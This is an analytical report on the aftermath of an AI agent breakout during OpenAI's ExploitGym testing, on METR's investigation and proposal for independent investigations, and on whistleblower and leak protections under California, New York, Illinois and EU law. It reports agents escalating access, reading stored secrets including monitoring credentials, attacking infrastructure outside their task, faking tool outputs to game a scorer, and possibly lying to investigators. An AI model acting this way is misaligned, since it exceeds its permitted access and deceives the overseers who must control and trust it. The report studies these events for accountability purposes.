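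OpenAI may have made such inquiries harder around the start of October, when it dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak says the company told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three wrote that colleagues were now "afraid to speak". Whichever account is right, the next employee OpenAI asks to help an outside investigator will probably want written rules about what they may share.

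### What the state attorneys general asked for

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI that its "misconduct" required a significant response. They asked it to preserve its internal reviews of the incident, any complaints or recommendations about test safeguards, and all material about the staff involved. They also demanded that nobody face retaliation for protected whistleblowing.

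Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, accusing the company of a "complete lack of oversight". The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to identify every employee involved in the incident or in the testing that led to it. Another request covers every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that this second request has no date limit and is not confined to the Hugging Face test. OpenAI must include contact details for the people it identifies, and must list who wrote and received any document it withholds as privileged.

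The state has good reasons to ask about employees who warned their managers. They are the best witnesses to what the managers knew, and a company may be slow to volunteer their names. According to The Next Web, the subpoena and the earlier demand to protect whistleblowers work together. That is plausible for an employee whose warning was ignored and who would be glad to tell somebody.

Just culture works less well for the on-call staff of 27 June. Their names would go to an Alabama office that has already announced that the company had no proper oversight, and nothing in the subpoena protects them if they explain their mistake frankly. OpenAI could promise not to discipline them, but it could not promise to keep their answers from that office, so a sensible engineer would speak to a lawyer before speaking to a postmortem reviewer.

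Alabama's request for names could lead some employees to put more concerns in writing, so that the record shows they spoke up. Others may stay silent to keep their names off a government list, or raise concerns only in conversation, where nobody can later prove that a manager heard them. Nobody has measured which reaction is more common. Alabama could have reduced the risk of deterring written warnings by asking first for the concerns with the names removed, and then for the names of the few people whose evidence it needed.

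By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several more attorneys general had also opened inquiries, according to Nguyen and colleagues. An employee who talks to one of them may have to repeat the account to the others, and any small difference between versions could look like a lie.

### Treating a model as an insider

A month before the attack, a memo from the AI safety company Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network had proposed applying insider-threat methods to the models themselves. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about models in government. A model with access to classified files can do the same kinds of harm as a human insider, yet most government rules define an insider as a person. The memo recommends testing models under hostile conditions before giving them access, much as employers vet staff, then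 monitoring them continuously and revoking their access if they show disqualifying behaviour.

The comparison fits the OpenAI agents fairly well. They started with legitimate access to a software tool and used it to gain much wider access. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that they also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

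Suspecting a model also does much less harm than suspecting an employee. Constant surveillance does not make a model resentful, and a needless pause wastes computing time but damages nobody's reputation. Under the earlier formula, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*), a company that thinks an escape would be 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm should pause a test when the probability of an escape is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Treating an employee as a suspect on such slight evidence would be grossly unfair. By this standard, the June run should have stopped even if the responders had good reason to think that nothing was wrong.

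Discipline, however, works on employees because they have something to lose. A model has no career, visa or pension, so the threat of dismissal does not deter it, and a promise of leniency gives it no reason to confess. Training is the nearest equivalent to reward and punishment, and it can go wrong in a similar way. Sabin reports that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models in training after they used unintended methods, which may have reinforced the behaviour. Developers also worry that a model penalised for its written reasoning would learn to write more innocent-sounding reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning, a policy a little like protected testimony.

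The model's account of itself may also be unreliable. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts that METR studied contained faked tool outputs. The fakes METR found were small, obvious trials meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. METR could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. To get through the transcripts, METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for about 5% of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

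The agents had written down much of their reasoning as they worked, including the admission that the attack was outside their task. The investigators could read this reasoning, and in this respect they had better evidence than any investigator gets from a person. That advantage may not last. Blumenthal notes that OpenAI itself described GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, as "less monitorable".

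The substitution test, which asks whether peers would have acted the same way, gives odd results for models. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Employees would clearly pass the test with that much agreement among peers, but nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, so their agreement shows only how that model behaves in that situation.

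It makes more sense to keep the model and change the situation. OpenAI did so after the incident and found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the system prompt and supporting software of ordinary ChatGPT. A developer can put a model through nearly the same situation a thousand times with different instructions, which an investigator can't do with an employee. The result suggests that OpenAI's choice of test conditions mattered a great deal, which supports Nguyen and colleagues' objection to treating the agents as the culprits.

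The insider label is sometimes misleading. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four security tests in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the real internet by mistake. If an employer told a guard to break into a supposedly empty training building but gave the wrong address, most people would blame the employer. Anthropic also needs to explain why it missed the signs, because one of the four incidents happened in January 2026 and nobody noticed it until August.

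A company can restrict a suspicious model at once, without waiting to establish what it "intended", and still investigate its staff in a way that helps them speak openly. The insider-threat investigation and the just-culture review conflict much less when the first concerns the model and the second concerns the staff. The conflict returns if an employee may have instructed the AI agents to attack, or if an executive knowingly accepted the risk.

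### METR's call for independent investigations

METR wants outside investigation to become routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal, which came out just before the agreement with OpenAI. Companies would log every incident in which an agent clearly acted against its developers' or users' intentions. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at four companies. Independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones, reconstructing events and looking for the root cause in training. METR admits this work could take months.

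| Access that METR proposes | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, about the agents and the data |
| Searching the training data for causes | Outside the scope |
| Judging the planned repairs | Outside the scope |

The proposal is much stronger on models than on people. It includes staff interviews, but its main questions are about the model's motives and how training produced them. An investigator could answer them all and still not know why the on-call staff let the run continue. METR's researchers are well qualified to study a model's behaviour, but somebody who has investigated control rooms or hospital wards should examine the June decision.

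Voluntary access also leaves the company in control of what the public learns. METR later agreed with Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. Disclosing the removals is better than silence, but readers still have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

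Blumenthal wants Congress to make independent audits mandatory. A law could give investigators the access that METR had to negotiate and that American air accident investigators already have. If it gave them only that power, an AI company's staff would face another official who could compel them to talk and then pass on what they said. England's health investigators can also compel answers, but must keep them confidential with few exceptions. An investigator of AI incidents with the same power and duty could ask the staff on call on 27 June what they were thinking, and would have a fair chance of an honest answer.

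## Whistleblowers and leakers: when the person reporting is also under suspicion

Independent investigators depend on employees to bring them evidence, which the employees usually have to copy first. Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a confidential document showing that hundreds of colleagues could download the model weights unnoticed. She saves a copy at eleven at night, and the audit log entry is the same whatever she does with the copy next. If she sends it to the company's safety team, she has made an internal safety report. If she sends it to the state attorney general, she may have made a legally protected disclosure, for which the law forbids her employer to punish her. Sending it to a newspaper would be a leak, and selling it to a foreign intelligence service would be espionage.

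| | Recipient | Usual purpose | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety report | Manager, safety team, board or company hotline | A repair | Depends on company policy; the law sometimes protects it too |
| Protected disclosure | A person or agency that the law names | Enforcement or a warning | The employer may not retaliate |
| Leak to the press | Reporter | Publicity, sometimes revenge | Little protection in the United States, some in the EU |
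| Espionage | Foreign government or its agent | That government's benefit | A crime |

These kinds of disclosure overlap, because a report to a manager can also have legal protection. Since 2016, American law has protected people who share a trade secret in confidence with a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law, but it does not extend this protection to people who send the secret to a reporter. Investigators who confront the researcher the next morning may be asking about her purpose before she has decided what to do with her copy.

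### Two teams looking at one employee

A security team hunting for leaks will look for people who open documents outside their own project, save copies, talk to outsiders and seem unhappy with management. An employee preparing a serious safety report may do all of this.

Suppose that in a company of 5,000, 200 people a year copy files in an unusual way for ordinary work, 20 do it to support a safety complaint, 5 to inform a reporter and 1 to help a foreign government. If the company's software flags all 226 and the security team questions each of them, it will question 20 people with safety complaints for every spy. Narrowing the search to employees who have criticised management would make this worse, because it would remove most of the 200 people copying files for ordinary work but keep most of the 20 complainants. It could also miss the spy, who has good reason never to criticise anyone.

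An anonymous hotline does not guarantee that the person reporting stays anonymous. If only six people opened the document attached to a report that month, the security team may need only an afternoon to identify the sender.

Companies seldom explain how they run leak inquiries. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of them had raised a safety concern. OpenAI and the safety staff it fired around the start of October 2026 disagree about why they were dismissed, much as OpenAI and another safety researcher did in 2024.

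### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a team working on the safety of advanced AI. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information first reported, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, that he and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, had been fired for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what either man had allegedly leaked.

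Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in a podcast interview, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises. He had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important research secrets. He showed it to some colleagues and leaders, most of whom found it helpful. A few weeks later, he says, the company had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. HR then gave him a formal warning.

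The alleged leak was a different document, a brainstorming paper about future safety and security measures that Aschenbrenner had sent to three outside researchers for feedback, NDTV reported. He says such sharing was normal at OpenAI and that he had removed anything sensitive. The company reportedly objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner replied that OpenAI had already published its aim of solving the alignment problem within four years. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a deadline for a research goal is not quite a forecast of when AGI will arrive, although readers could easily infer one from the other.

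He also says that a company lawyer asked what he thought about AI progress and the government's role, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. The lawyer asked what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed chief executive Sam Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. In July 2024, a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security, including an incident that OpenAI said it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. He had described an incident from his time there, so one side may have the dates wrong, or they may mean different events.

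Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree mainly about what the company told him when it dismissed him. He says it gave the security memo as the reason "this is a firing and not a warning". Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* that if this is true, Aschenbrenner was probably the victim of retaliation, and the personnel department regarded OpenAI's own board as an opponent. There is no published record of the conversation to confirm Aschenbrenner's account, but he was there and his account is specific, while OpenAI's denial is brief.

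OpenAI could have settled part of this with the substitution test, by checking how many comparable colleagues had sent similar documents to outside researchers and how it had treated them. If many had done so without consequences, sending the document was a poor reason to dismiss him. The lawyer's questions about loyalty are also hard to explain if the inquiry concerned only one document. A security team might call them a normal search for motive, but colleagues who heard about them could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was investigating opinions.

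### Whom California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has since addressed part of this problem. It prohibits developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses certain information. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

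Commentators disagree about how many people SB 53 protects. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee quite narrow. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the definition is ambiguous but probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety. The act does not protect contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Employees the act does not cover can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation of the law, including SB 53, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law.

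Protection also depends on who receives the report. A covered employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), although Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* invites the public to report critical safety incidents through its portal. An employee who used the portal to warn of a catastrophic danger that broke no law might therefore not be protected.

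The act protects employees most strongly in court. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee must first show that reporting was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This rule would have suited Aschenbrenner's case well had it existed in 2024. If OpenAI did tell him that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo, the company would have struggled to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

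He would also have had to convince a court that he was a covered employee, that board members had authority over him, and that weak security amounted to a catastrophic danger or a violation. The last point is easier to argue now, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their practices for securing unreleased weights and to follow them. But the act would not have protected his message to the three outside researchers, so one employee can be both a protected whistleblower and an alleged leaker.

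SB 53 also requires large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported, and must share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. LawAI points out that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but must meet the stricter "reasonable cause" standard to claim protection from retaliation. Somebody with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law.

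LawAI adds that the state's labour commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, while fines for other violations of SB 53 can reach $1 million. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent, and the court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act contained a whistleblower section, but the final version left it out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The omission matters less than it seems to, because New York's general whistleblower law is already broader than California's. LawAI notes that New York's general law protects contractors and covers dangers to even one person.

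The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* could make things harder for employees. It expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that another person was responsible for the harm from an incident, and it defines a person to include individuals. A company could therefore blame an engineer. This may be fair if the engineer was a saboteur, but the company would have a motive to reach that conclusion.

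Illinois largely copied California. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency as well as to the attorney general, which avoids the problem with California's list. The law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith disclosures of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* highlights the law's requirement for annual outside audits from 2028. The auditors will check compliance with the rules on safety frameworks, but they have no duty to examine how the company treats people who raise concerns.

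The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, and the European AI Office accepts anonymous reports. People who go to the press keep their protection in some circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. The directive also covers copying information, as the researcher did late at night. A person who makes a protected report is not liable for obtaining the information unless doing so was a crime in itself, such as breaking into a computer.

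| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Safety-related employees; others for reporting violations | Employees and contractors, under general law | Safety-related employees; others for reporting violations | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff |
| Protection for going to the press | Not under SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act | Not under SB 315's AI provisions | In some circumstances |
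| Company's deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | Whistleblower rules for the AI Act since August 2026 |

### Reporting an incident before anyone knows the cause

Companies have their own reporting duties, whether or not an employee comes forward. In California, a company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York and Illinois, it must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. An employee's safety report could provide that information and so start the reporting period, even while the security team is investigating the same employee for copying documents.

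The state laws treat the theft of model weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If an employee quietly sold the weights to a competitor, the company would normally have nothing to report, at least until someone used them to cause serious harm.

The European rules have a different gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, developers must report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models "without undue delay", but only once a model is on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal. The American state laws also apply to internal models, and their reporting forms must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

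Investigators may be able to identify the account that made a change within three days, but they can rarely establish the motive that quickly. In the Beijing case, IT staff traced the deletion to Wang's computer in about 17 hours, but the courts did not resolve his case until almost two years later. More than two months after OpenAI found the hidden recorder, the lawyers still disagree about its purpose. Even California's 15 days would have been too short to establish the motive in either case.

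None of the three states requires a company to state a motive. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the form also covers internal use. After 72 hours, a company could truthfully write, for example: "Someone used an employee's account to alter the model's weights without approval. Two people were injured after following its advice. We have restored an earlier version. We do not yet know who made the change or why." It should avoid "rogue employee" and "human error" because each is a conclusion about intent.

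A premature explanation also carries a legal risk. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that blamed an employee after reading one log entry might struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

Companies may amend a report when they learn more, but the state laws do not require them to. If a company reports an apparent accident and discovers a month later that it was sabotage, the reporting rules alone would let it withhold that finding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is better designed. Companies that sign it must make their first report within 2 to 15 days, as Delaney and colleagues note. They then send updates, followed by a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

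The states exempt these reports from public records laws, so an engineer's name is less likely to reach a newspaper. But officials may pass the reports on to other parts of government, and nothing in the three laws stops a prosecutor from using what an engineer told the company. LawAI observes that staff who do not know their employer has reported an incident may report it to the attorney general themselves, so a company that follows the need-to-know rule strictly could prompt the disclosures it wants to avoid. To reduce that risk, it could tell staff that it has filed a report without revealing whom it suspects.

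### What companies promise people who raise concerns

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after a public dispute about agreements that restricted what departing staff could say. The policy offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may go to government agencies. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report breaches of that policy to the executive responsible for it. Anthropic also promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them take reports about that executive to the board. Google's code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind's staff, forbids retaliation against workers who report a possible violation or take part in an investigation.

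These promises all protect the act of reporting, but none of them by itself protects an engineer from discipline for the mistake they report. Policies often protect people who report "in good faith", which helps someone whose warning turns out to be wrong. The engineer from the 3 a.m. case has the opposite problem, because their report would be accurate and would show that they skipped the review.

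The state laws do not fill this gap. California allows a company to discipline a covered employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim, and neither California nor Illinois requires the internal channel to excuse honest mistakes. Both states also let the company choose who investigates a report, so it could legally assign the security team that hunts for leaks.

A written promise to excuse honest errors and well-meant shortcuts would close much of this gap. An outside firm could also remove identifying details from hotline reports. The security team should not be allowed to search access logs to find out who wrote a report, except in an emergency that the policy defines in advance.

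Leak inquiries need a separate check before the security team questions or searches an employee. The team could send its evidence to an outside lawyer, who would also know whether the employee had recently raised a safety concern under their own name. If so, the managers whom the employee criticised would take no part in deciding whether to go ahead. The lawyer would have to review every leak inquiry, because reviewing only those into people who had complained would reveal who had complained.

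A spy or saboteur might file a safety report to protect themselves, but the lawyer's dated notes would help show that the suspicion came before the report. The check would fail for an employee who had complained anonymously, because the lawyer would not know about the complaint.
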